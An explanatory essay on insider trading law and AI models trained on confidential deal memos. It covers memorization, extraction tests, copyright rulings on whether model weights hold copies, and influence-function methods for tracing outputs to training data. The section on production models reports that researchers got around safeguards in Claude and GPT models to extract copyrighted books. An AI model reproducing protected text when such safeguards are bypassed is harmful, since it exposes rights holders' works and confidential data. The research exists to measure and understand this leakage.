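It did so against Virtu Americas, a broker that processed about a quarter of the market orders placed by US retail investors, according to the SEC complaint quoted in NYU's Securities Enforcement Empirical Database. Virtu also carried out trades for large institutions and had traders who bought and sold for the firm itself. Gesmer recounts that in 2018 and 2019 employees could see the institutions' completed trades through a shared login. Bloomberg Law's *Virtu to Pay $2.5 Million in SEC's Client Trade Data Case* (2025) reports the SEC's allegation that "virtually all employees" had access to customers' names and to what they had traded,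 at what price and in what volume. A trader who saw that a pension fund had bought a large block of shares might guess that the fund would buy more the next day, and buy shares before it did.

The SEC sued the broker Virtu Americas and its parent company, Virtu Financial, in September 2023. In December 2025 Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a final judgment without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) notes that the SEC dropped its negligence-based fraud claims against both companies, even though it had defeated a motion to dismiss them, which left the claim about inadequate policies. Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) concludes that weak controls can lead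 to enforcement without evidence that anyone misused the information.

Virtu concerned human traders' access to customer records, and commentators such as Gesmer infer that it extends to AI models and training data. The inference is plausible, because a firm can misuse order data through a model as well as through a login. But the login in Virtu showed employees the records themselves, while a model trained on those records may be unable to reproduce any. The SEC would have to argue that misuse through the model was foreseeable. Michael and colleagues add that the law requires only reasonable controls, which courts judge partly by what other firms do, and the industry has not yet settled on a standard for AI.

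They still think this duty may expose firms to more direct risk than a traditional insider trading claim, and the bank's case supports them. The SEC could object that the bank trained a model on its deal memos and then gave its traders access to the model. It would not need to know whether the memo affected the advice on B.

### When the secret is public or stale

Suppose the trader asks the model about B the day after A announces the deal. The model's weights have not changed, but the main fact in the memos is now public, and buying B's shares because of it is lawful. The memos may contain other facts that are still secret, such as the highest price A is willing to pay, which would be valuable if a rival bidder appeared. The announcement therefore removes the inside-information problem only for the facts it disclosed.

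Stale information is also less likely to be material, so Michael and colleagues advise firms to record when they received each set of restricted data. But Gesmer worries that a model can still hold patterns from such data months later. Suppose a broker trains a model on a fund's orders from last year, and the fund always spreads large purchases over three days. Those orders are no longer news, but when the fund starts buying again, a model that has learned the habit could predict the next two days of orders, and that prediction may still be material.

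### Deals inferred from public facts

A model that never saw the memo might still work out that B is a takeover target. It might notice that B has little debt, that its founder is about to retire and that its competitors have all been buying companies of its size. Trading on such a conclusion is usually legal, even if nobody else has reached it. Under what US lawyers call the mosaic theory, an analyst may combine public information with nonpublic details, as long as none of those details is material by itself and no duty forbids using them. Axelrod and Engelmyer write in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* that the Supreme Court appeared to accept this theory in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), but that several prominent defendants, including the hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam, have since tried the argument and lost.

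EU law has a similar principle, which protects research based on publicly available data. Poelzig and Dittrich cite an example from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority: a passenger on a train sees a factory burning and calls a broker to sell shares in its owner. The passenger has done nothing wrong, since anyone on the train could have seen the fire. Poelzig and Dittrich apply the same reasoning to a fund that uses AI to count cars in supermarket parking lots from satellite images and predict sales. Most investors can't afford to do this, but Poelzig and Dittrich think what matters is that they are legally free to.

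Gesmer lists inference as one of the difficulties AI creates for insider trading law, because a model's conclusions may be as valuable as an insider's knowledge. Value alone does not make a trade illegal, and if the model used only public facts, nobody breached a duty. But it is hard to tell whether the model used only public facts, because a model trained on the memo and one trained only on public documents could give the trader the same advice for the same stated reasons. To rely on the mosaic theory, the bank would have to show that the memo did not contribute to the advice, and public stated reasons are not enough to show that.

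### Trades in a related company

A bank that advises on A's purchase of B will normally stop its traders from buying either company's shares. But the model might recommend C, B's closest competitor, whose share price may rise when investors wonder who will be bought next. Lawyers call this shadow trading, and the SEC's first case about it is *SEC v. Panuwat*.

Matthew Panuwat was an executive at Medivation, a cancer drug company. In August 2016 the chief executive emailed him that Pfizer would probably buy the company soon. Seven minutes later he bought options on shares of Incyte, another drug company (Wilson, MacKay and colleagues, 2026, *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?*). Incyte's shares rose 7.7% when the deal became public, and Panuwat made about $107,000. A jury found him liable in 2024, and the judge imposed a penalty of three times his profit. According to The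 Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*, the court reasoned that the news about Medivation was also material to Incyte because both companies belonged to a niche of the drug market.

Panuwat's duty came largely from Medivation's insider trading policy, which barred employees from using the company's secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company." The policy also mentioned collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argues that this list is complete and that Incyte fit none of its categories. When the Ninth Circuit heard his appeal on June 11, 2026, Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's broader reading a "stretch," according to Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026). Judge Jacqueline Nguyen suggested that the SEC could still win if there was any evidence that the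 two companies competed. VanDyke also pressed the SEC on whether a written policy overrides an employee's more general duty to a company that entrusts them with its secrets. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Wilson and colleagues.

If written policies prove decisive, the bank's own rules about AI could determine what its duty covers. Manabat warns that a policy defining what a firm's AI systems may do could give regulators a basis for an enforcement action, as Medivation's policy did. That risk gives firms a reason not to write such policies, even though Manabat thinks they should.

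Gesmer draws a bolder lesson from *Panuwat*, that juries may accept probabilistic theories when trading patterns and a system's internal design support them. The verdict only weakly supports this, because the jury had very clear evidence of timing in an email and a purchase seven minutes later. If a model finished training weeks before it recommended C, there is no comparable moment when it was exposed to the information.

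The bank might try to list every related company in advance and block trades in all of them. Wilson and colleagues tested one way to make such a list. They took 30 companies that had been takeover targets and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, the section of each company's annual report in which managers discuss its results. The model named similar companies and then scored their similarity from their own reports. It ranked Incyte third among the companies similar to Medivation. But across all 30 deals, similarity had almost no correlation with the size of price moves on the day of the announcement. The correlation was 0.07 over 217 observations, which could easily be chance.

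The Medivation result is weak evidence that anyone could have picked out Incyte beforehand, because the model's training data probably included news about Panuwat's case. The overall result is more informative, but it covers only one way of finding related companies, and insiders may have better ones. The court record in *Panuwat* included a chart from investment bankers that put Medivation and Incyte in the same small group of cancer-drug companies.

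### Asking a model for an innocent reason

Axelrod and Engelmyer consider a trader who, unlike those discussed so far, knows the secret. This person has a tip, asks an AI model about the company and gets a detailed analysis in favor of buying. If prosecutors investigate, the person can say that the analysis was the reason for the trade. A model could have given Ross Frankel, the analyst in *Teicher*, a better list of reasons than the one he rehearsed, and could have done so before he placed the order.

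Axelrod and Engelmyer think this might create reasonable doubt in a court that requires proof of use, but would help little where knowing possession is enough. They concede that a defendant could have done something similar with Google searches ten years ago, though a model makes it much easier to produce a coherent argument.

Even under a use standard, the defense has a weakness, because the analysis may explain why the shares were worth buying but not why the person asked about that company on that day. A model could probably write a favorable analysis of hundreds of companies. If the person asked about this one because of the tip, a jury could still find that the tip was a significant factor in the purchase. The defense would be much stronger if the person had asked the model about the same forty companies every Monday for a year and regularly bought the ones it favored. It would be much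 weaker if the chat history showed that the person first asked an hour after the tip, got a lukewarm answer and kept rephrasing the question until the model recommended buying.

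## Memorization: what the weights hold

If the bank deletes every copy of the takeover memo but keeps the model it trained on the memo, whether it still holds the memo depends on what training left in the weights. Copyright lawsuits raise a similar question. Authors call language models giant copy machines, while technology companies say the weights contain only "statistical correlations." In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download, and found that neither description fits every book.

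### Text, facts and patterns

A model has memorized a passage if its weights store it in a form that allows exact or nearly exact reproduction. Verbatim memorization is the exact case. Extractable memorization covers only the passages that somebody can get the model to output. It may leave out a lot, since weights can hold text that no known prompt brings out. But extraction proves memorization. If a user types the first line of a novel and the model writes the next three pages correctly, the text must have come from the weights, because the prompt did not contain it and three pages are too much to guess by chance.

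A model can learn a fact without memorizing the text that states it. Suppose the memo contains the sentence "Following Tuesday's call, A will offer $40 for each B share." A model that can finish this sentence from its first three words has memorized text. A model that answers "A" when someone asks who will buy B has learned the fact, even if it can't reproduce a line of the memo. A model trained on hundreds of deal memos may also have learned a general pattern, such as that buyers like companies with low debt and a founder close to retirement, which it can apply to companies that appear in none of the memos.

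A model can also have memorized the text without being able to use the fact it states. The findings Gao and colleagues cite suggest that it might recite the sentence about the $40 offer and still fail to name B's buyer.

Copyright protects wording, while insider trading law covers information about a takeover, however it is worded. A bank could search its model for memorized text, find none, and still have a model that reveals the deal in a paraphrase.

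### How researchers measure it

The usual test for memorization starts with 100 tokens from a document in the training data. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens, roughly 38 words, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most likely next token, so the test gives a single yes or no. But in ordinary use, models pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different continuations. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed measuring how many times a user would have to prompt the model before the passage is likely to appear.

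A researcher can calculate the chance that a model will reproduce a passage without sending the prompt thousands of times. They run the whole passage through the model once and multiply together the probabilities it gave to each correct token. If the model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, the chance of getting them all right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. For 100 tokens, it falls to about 0.0027%. A long passage therefore has a noticeable chance of appearing only if the model gives almost every correct token a probability close to 100%.

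Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of generating it. This is a strict threshold because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token. To check that the model couldn't meet it by luck, they ran the same test on books published in 2025, after the training data for Meta's Llama 3.1 models ended. For the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, they extracted only the copyright notice and popular quotations. The most likely of the other passages had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

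They also tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. They could extract only a few famous quotations from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The model had presumably learned these from other websites and books. Extraction therefore shows that a model trained on some copy of a passage, but not which copy. If a plaintiff's book quotes the Bible, extracting that quotation is weak evidence that the model trained on the book.

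### Why a failed attempt does not show absence

If a passage appears with probability p in one attempt, the probability that it never appears in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

If a passage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on each attempt, a tester would miss it about 90% of the time with a hundred attempts and about 37% of the time with a thousand. A 95% chance of seeing it takes about 3,000 attempts. A tester who has tried a thousand times and seen nothing can be fairly confident that the chance per attempt is below 0.3%, but can't conclude that it is zero.

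This calculation also assumes one fixed prompt, but the result depends heavily on the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, 50 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* at a time, they could extract about 12.5% of the book. With 800 tokens at a time, they could extract nearly 80%, so they would have badly underestimated what the weights held if they had stopped at 50. Parts of the Coates book, however, stayed below the threshold at every prompt length they tried.

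The method of choosing tokens also affects how many tries it takes to extract a memorized passage. Beam search follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most likely ones. It sometimes produces a passage on the first try that would take about a thousand tries with ordinary sampling.

The result of a test therefore depends heavily on who runs it. A regulator who already has the bank's memo can type in its first paragraph and see whether the model continues it correctly. A trader who has never seen the memo doesn't know how it begins, and may never happen to enter a prompt that produces the text. The trader might still get the fact by asking a plain question about B.

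### What makes memorization likelier

Repetition is the best-supported cause of memorization. Each time a passage recurs in the training data, the training program adjusts the weights again to predict it better. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested, which came from several companies, all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*. Both contain famous lines that many websites have copied. Models also tended to memorize more of popular books than of obscure ones, probably for the same reason.

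Larger models usually memorize more. Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of the Coates book, while the 8B version memorized far less. But size doesn't predict the result for every book, and models of similar size can differ a lot. Newer Llama models typically memorized more than older ones of about the same size, so how developers train a model must matter too.

Distinctiveness could make text either easier or harder for a model to reproduce. An unusual opening points to one document, so a model should be able to continue it more easily than "Please find attached", which could lead almost anywhere. This fits the finding about longer prompts, since each extra line narrows down where the text could have come from. But distinctive text is often rare, and a model that has seen it only once has had little chance to memorize it.

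The bank's memo is distinctive but appears once among a million documents, so the model has probably not memorized it word for word. It could have if engineers trained it on the memos several times, as is common in fine-tuning, or if the banker pasted the same paragraph into forty emails that were also in the training data.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Cooper and colleagues took their 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They picked 100 at random and the rest deliberately, including bestsellers and books by authors who were suing Meta. They tested 100-token passages starting every ten characters from the beginning of each book, which came to about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

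They then calculated how much of each book the extractable text covers. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the plaintiffs. All three models were trained on both books. Each column uses a different minimum probability, and the last counts only text that the model produces at least half the time.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
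|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*, with less than 2% of their text extractable from either of the larger Llama models in the table, even at the 0.1% threshold. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 49% of *The Alchemist*. Two models of similar size from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized only about 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*.

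Averages hide these exceptions. When the researchers drew passages at random from all of Books3, they could extract only about 0.6% of them from Llama 3.1 70B. A company could truthfully cite that figure in court to show that memorization is rare, but Orwell's publisher couldn't use it to judge how much of *1984* the model had memorized. Similarly, a low average across a million documents would not reassure the bank if the one memorized document were the takeover memo.

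A reader would need half of the book to extract the other half in short pieces, so the researchers also tried to recover *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B in one go. They prompted the model with the start of the first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D," and let it continue from its own output, adding only the chapter headings. Using beam search, they got a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in details such as spacing and capitalization. They call this an extreme case, and the method would not recover most of the other books they tested.

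Commercial products are harder to test because their developers keep the weights private and add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from four such products in August and September 2025. They counted only runs of at least 100 words that matched the original almost exactly and in order. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models, but not in the other two.

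These are the best single runs, and the settings differed for each product, so the results are not a ranking. In most of the experiments on books still in copyright, the researchers recovered 10% or less of the text, even though they had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. But they recovered nearly all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including two in copyright.

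The figure for GPT-4.1 is weak evidence of how much of the book its weights hold. The model reproduced part of the first chapter and then refused to continue, which it could have done whether or not its weights hold the rest. A better safeguard changes what users can extract without changing what the weights hold.

### Two courts on whether a model contains a copy

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled within a week of each other and reached opposite conclusions on whether a model's weights contained a copy of works from its training data.

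The London case was *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty, which licenses photographs, had accepted that it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and had dropped that part of its case. After Stability blocked the relevant prompts, Getty also dropped its claim about the images the model produced, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that the remaining claim was that Stability had imported, possessed or dealt with an "infringing copy", knowing or having reason to believe that it was one.

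On November 4, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim. She accepted that the law covers intangible things, so a file of weights could in principle be an infringing copy. But the weights had never contained or stored any of Getty's photographs, according to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026). Stability would have lost on the other elements of the claim. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge found evidence that the training had used Getty's photographs, that offering the weights for download in the UK counted as importing them, and that Stability would have had reason to know if the model were an infringing copy.

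Getty has appealed. It originally argued that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done so in the UK, and it now argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy, as Tobitt (2025) reports. The judge gave permission to appeal because the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Getty was due to put the argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, the way a developer made a model could be enough to make it an infringing copy under UK law, even if no one could recover anything from the weights.

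In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich court ruled on November 11 that the models behind ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics without any deceptive prompting. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the weights and that it did not need to settle how memorization works in detail. Hogan Lovells explains that the court thought it irrelevant that the models store text as probabilities instead of as a plain copy, because EU law defines reproduction broadly. The court also noted that the memorized tokens' probabilities were "often close to 100%," according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

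OpenAI relied on German law's text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works to analyze them automatically. The court held that the exception didn't apply because song lyrics that remain in the finished model no longer serve any analysis. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

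The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in a case about the music generator Suno and six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young." According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which loses some detail but still counts as a copy. The comparison is reasonable for a song that the model reproduces from a simple prompt. It fits the model as a whole less well, because an MP3 player recovers the whole recording every time, while a model may reproduce one song almost perfectly and nothing recognizable of the next.

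Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the ruling against OpenAI stretches the word "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope and undermines the exception for data mining. The second objection has some force, because a developer usually can't predict which works a model will memorize, and so can't know when training it whether the exception will protect the result.

The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of this dispute. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges mentioned a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25, that would clarify the relevant law. *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave an opinion on November 3, 2026, in the Court's first case about generative AI. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that he suggested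 Google could be liable if answers from its Gemini model infringe copyright. The opinion advises the Court but does not bind it.

The Suno ruling and the London judgment reached opposite results, which *The Freelance* describes as a direct contradiction, but much of the difference comes from the evidence. The Munich judges had seen the model produce lyrics in response to simple prompts, while Getty had dropped its claim about outputs before the London judgment. Cooper and colleagues' results also suggest that asking whether a model contains a copy is too broad, because the answer depends on the book. For Llama 3.1 70B, the answer is yes for *Harry Potter* and more or less no for *Sandman Slim*.

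American courts have said less about the weights. According to Taylor Wessing, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* did not consider whether a model is a copy; he treated memorization only as a risk that the model's output might hurt sales, and he found little proof of that. The figures for Kadrey's own novel suggest that better proof might have been hard to find.

### Holding a document and using it

Storing material in a model's weights is most like possessing it when a rule forbids keeping the material at all. If a dating service deletes a customer's profile but its model can still recite it, the service has kept the text in a usable form. Extracting the profile from the model would be strong evidence that the service broke the rule, but a failed attempt would not show that it complied, for the reasons already given. The model might also hold the facts about the customer in another form.

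Extracting a document from a model is not enough to prove possession in an insider trading case, where possession means knowingly holding the information. Suppose an investigator extracts the takeover memo from the bank's model. This proves that the memo, or at least some copy of its text, was in the training data and that the weights still hold it, but not that anyone whose knowledge counts as the bank's was aware of the deal when the trader bought B's shares. Testing can even create that awareness. If a compliance officer runs the same test before the trade and reads the memo, she has learned the secret, and the bank can no longer say that nobody who worked on the model knew.

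Under a use standard, extraction proves that the model used a text only when the answer is itself the memorized text. If the trader asks about B and the model prints the memo, the model has used the memo. But the trader in the example got a recommendation based on B's debt and cash. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce *Harry Potter* almost in full, but that doesn't show that it used the novel to answer a question about descaling a kettle. The bank's model might likewise have memorized every word of the memo without using it in the recommendation.

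An extraction test also cannot rule out use, because the memo may have made the model more likely to recommend B even if none of the memo's text can be extracted. An investigator would have to find out what the model would have recommended if it had not been trained on the memo.

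## Influence: whether training data changed an output

To find out whether the takeover memo affected the advice, the bank could retrain its model without the memo, changing nothing else, and then give the new model B's filings and ask the same question. The memo made a difference if the new model is much less likely to recommend buying, and no difference if it is just as likely to.

This comparison with the counterfactual model makes "use" testable. *GUDA* (2026), which concerns the diffusion models behind many image generators, defines the influence of a group of training examples in the same way, by comparing models trained with and without the group. It does not claim to identify the cause of a single event. A court has to decide about a single event, the purchase of B's shares, so it also has to get from "models trained on the memo recommend B more often" to "the memo led to this recommendation."

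### Retraining and its costs

Retraining without the document is the reference test because it produces the model needed for comparison, while other methods only estimate what that model would do. The amount of retraining depends on when the document was added. The bank added its memos by fine-tuning, so it can return to the original model and repeat only the fine-tuning, leaving out the memo in question. If the memo had been in the first and largest round of training, the developer would have to repeat that whole round. Someone who doesn't know which document to suspect would need a separate run for each of a million documents.

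A single retrained model is also weak evidence. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that no method can attribute this variation to the data. Suppose the bank's model gives "buy" a probability of 0.62 and a model retrained without the memo gives it 0.60. If the probability varies between runs on the same data with a standard deviation of 0.05, chance alone could easily produce that gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real average gap of 0.02, the bank would need roughly 100 runs with the memo and 100 without it.

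Randomness in training also complicates checks of attribution methods, which trace outputs to training data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes a test that requires training a model on each of M subsets of the data with R different random seeds, for a total of M × R runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that the definition of influence should include this randomness. They treat each trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing an example changes the whole distribution. In a small demonstration, they found an example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

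Ilyas and Engstrom prefer to remove the randomness by using the same starting weights and the same order of documents in both runs, so that any difference between them comes from the data. This is closer to what a court wants to know, because it concerns the particular model that advised the trader. But Kwok and colleagues' results on tiny disturbances suggest that removing any document early in training, even an irrelevant one such as the canteen menu, might change the answer. The bank should therefore also remove harmless memos of similar length, one at a time, and check whether removing the takeover memo changes the answer more.

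### Influence functions step by step

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how removing a training example would change a model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied this technique from robust statistics to machine learning. The method calculates how the model would change if the example counted slightly more or less in training.

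Training looks for the weights, written θ, that minimize the average loss over n training examples. The loss L(z) measures how badly the model predicts an example z. For a language model, it is low when the model gives the correct tokens high probabilities. Now give z a small amount of extra emphasis, ε, so that training minimizes

average loss + ε × L(z).

At the best weights, no small change can reduce this total, so its slope is zero:

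∇(average loss) + ε∇L(z) = 0.

Here ∇L(z), the gradient, is a list with one entry for each weight, showing how fast the loss on z rises as that weight increases. Before anyone added the extra emphasis, the gradient of the average loss was zero. If the weights then shift by a small amount Δθ, that gradient becomes approximately HΔθ. H, the Hessian, is a table that shows how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight moves. Substituting this into the equation and solving for the shift gives

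Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, which undoes multiplication by H.

The last step is to find out what this shift does to a test case t, such as the answer "buy" to the trader's question. Multiply each weight's shift by that weight's effect on L(t) and add up the results, which is what the raised T in the next formula stands for. Per unit of extra emphasis, the loss on t changes at the rate

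−∇L(t)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z).

Each example originally counts for 1/n of the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n, as Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. The predicted change in the loss on t is (1/n)∇L(t)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z). If this is positive, removing z would make "buy" less likely, so z supported the recommendation. Some papers leave out the minus sign because they score removal instead of extra emphasis, so readers have to check which one a score describes.

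### A worked example with four numbers

A simple example is a model with a single weight, θ, which it predicts for every number it is given. The training data are 2, 4, 4 and 10, and the loss on each number x is half the squared error, ½(x − θ)². The θ that minimizes the total loss is the mean, 5.

We can estimate how dropping the 10 would change the mean. At θ = 5, the gradient for the 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, and H is 1, so giving the 10 more weight raises the mean at a rate of −1 × (−5) = 5. Dropping the 10 means setting ε to −1/4, so the estimated new mean is 5 − 5/4 = 3.75. The actual mean of 2, 4 and 4 is about 3.33.

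The estimate is too small because it follows a straight line, while the true mean follows the curve (5 + 10ε)/(1 + ε). The curve gets steeper as the 10 loses emphasis, because the total emphasis shrinks and each further cut moves the mean more. With n numbers, the estimate equals (n − 1)/n of the true shift, which is 75% here and 99.9% with a thousand numbers.

Predicting the loss on a test case adds a second straight-line approximation. If the test case is the number 3, its loss at the original mean is ½(3 − 5)² = 2. The formula predicts that dropping the 10 will change this by ¼ × 2 × (−5) = −2.5, giving a loss of −0.5, which is impossible because half a square can't be negative. The true loss after dropping the 10 is about 0.06.

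A language model has so many weights that a single example, even one memo among a million, can matter more than its share of the data suggests. A straight-line estimate of the effect of removing that memo may therefore be inaccurate. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) finds that the standard estimate performs poorly when a model has very many weights relative to its data, and proposes a correction.

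### Approximations for language models

The Hessian has one row and one column for each weight, so for a model with a billion weights it has a billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing out this table by computing only its products with particular lists of numbers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its table from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with about two million.

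Grosse and colleagues also found that influence falls almost to zero when key phrases appear in reverse order. So a memo containing the words "A will buy B" might have little measured influence on a sentence in which B comes before A.

Other methods leave out the Hessian or compress the gradients. *LoRIF* (Li, Le et al., 2026) applied influence functions to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The method processes the training data once, stores a compressed gradient for each example, and reuses those gradients for each new output. This makes it practical to estimate influence in large models, but checking the estimates still requires retraining.

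### Checks against retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, gets the best results in such checks. It works backward through every step of the actual training run to calculate exactly how the weight given to each example affected the result, rather than approximating the Hessian. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the true losses with the predicted ones. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the method ordered the results perfectly. MAGIC scored 0.96 on an image classifier, where existing methods scored 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned, it scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing.

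In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) checked the same calculation against 300 models retrained with 1% of the data removed and 300 with 5% removed. At 1%, it scored 0.995 for a small language model fine-tuned on simple stories and 0.909 for an image classifier. At 5%, the image score fell to 0.778, while the language score stayed above 0.99.

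For each output someone wants to explain, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this by covering 500 outputs with 50 of these calculations, and the score for the language model fell to 0.39. The computation is more manageable for the bank, which has only one recommendation to explain and only the fine-tuning to trace. But these tests removed at least 1% of the data at a time, and the bank would be removing one memo in a million. A method that predicts the effects of large deletions very well can still miss an effect that small. MAGIC also needs a training process in which small changes in the emphasis on training data have small, steady effects, and many standard processes have to be adjusted first.

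Methods that need less computation can still find text that affects what a model learns. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used EK-FAC to find the sentences that best supported a model's grasp of 15 points of grammar. For each point, they set aside sentences that directly showed the pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained from the same starting weights. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The drop was larger for all 15 points of grammar in all five models they tested. This is good evidence that influence scores reflect real effects of large groups of sentences.

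The results for facts are less encouraging. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on facts such as the capital of Poland. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one, and trained again. Accuracy on facts supported by Wikipedia fell only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, partly because the model did better on some other facts after the removal. For the facts the model lost, they checked the ten sentences an influence function had ranked highest. Only 19% mentioned both halves of the fact, and 66% mentioned just one. The researchers warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame."

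*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason for such failures. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When fifty did, TRAK found less than 10%, and another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Usually only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their effect on the score. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a token a probability of 99%, the gradient of that loss is only 1% as large as the one Yu and colleagues recommend. Combining their gradient with a score based only on each document's top-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by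 35 to 72 percentage points.

The bank's memo might be three pages long with only one sentence about the deal, which the model might have learned very well. A standard influence score could then rank that memo below one about B's office lease.

### Resemblance and influence

A document's resemblance to an output can be a poor guide to whether it influenced that output. *Computational Copyright* (2023), which studies AI-generated music, compared three automatic measures of similarity with the effects of retraining and found correlations close to zero. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, simple word matching did better than most influence methods, but their invented facts had distinctive names that made matching easy. Influence methods can also pick out a document that shares little wording with the output. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) reports that when researchers completely rewrote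 a training text but kept its topic, these methods still ranked the original highly. That is useful in the bank's case, because a recommendation to buy B's shares needn't share any wording with the memo.

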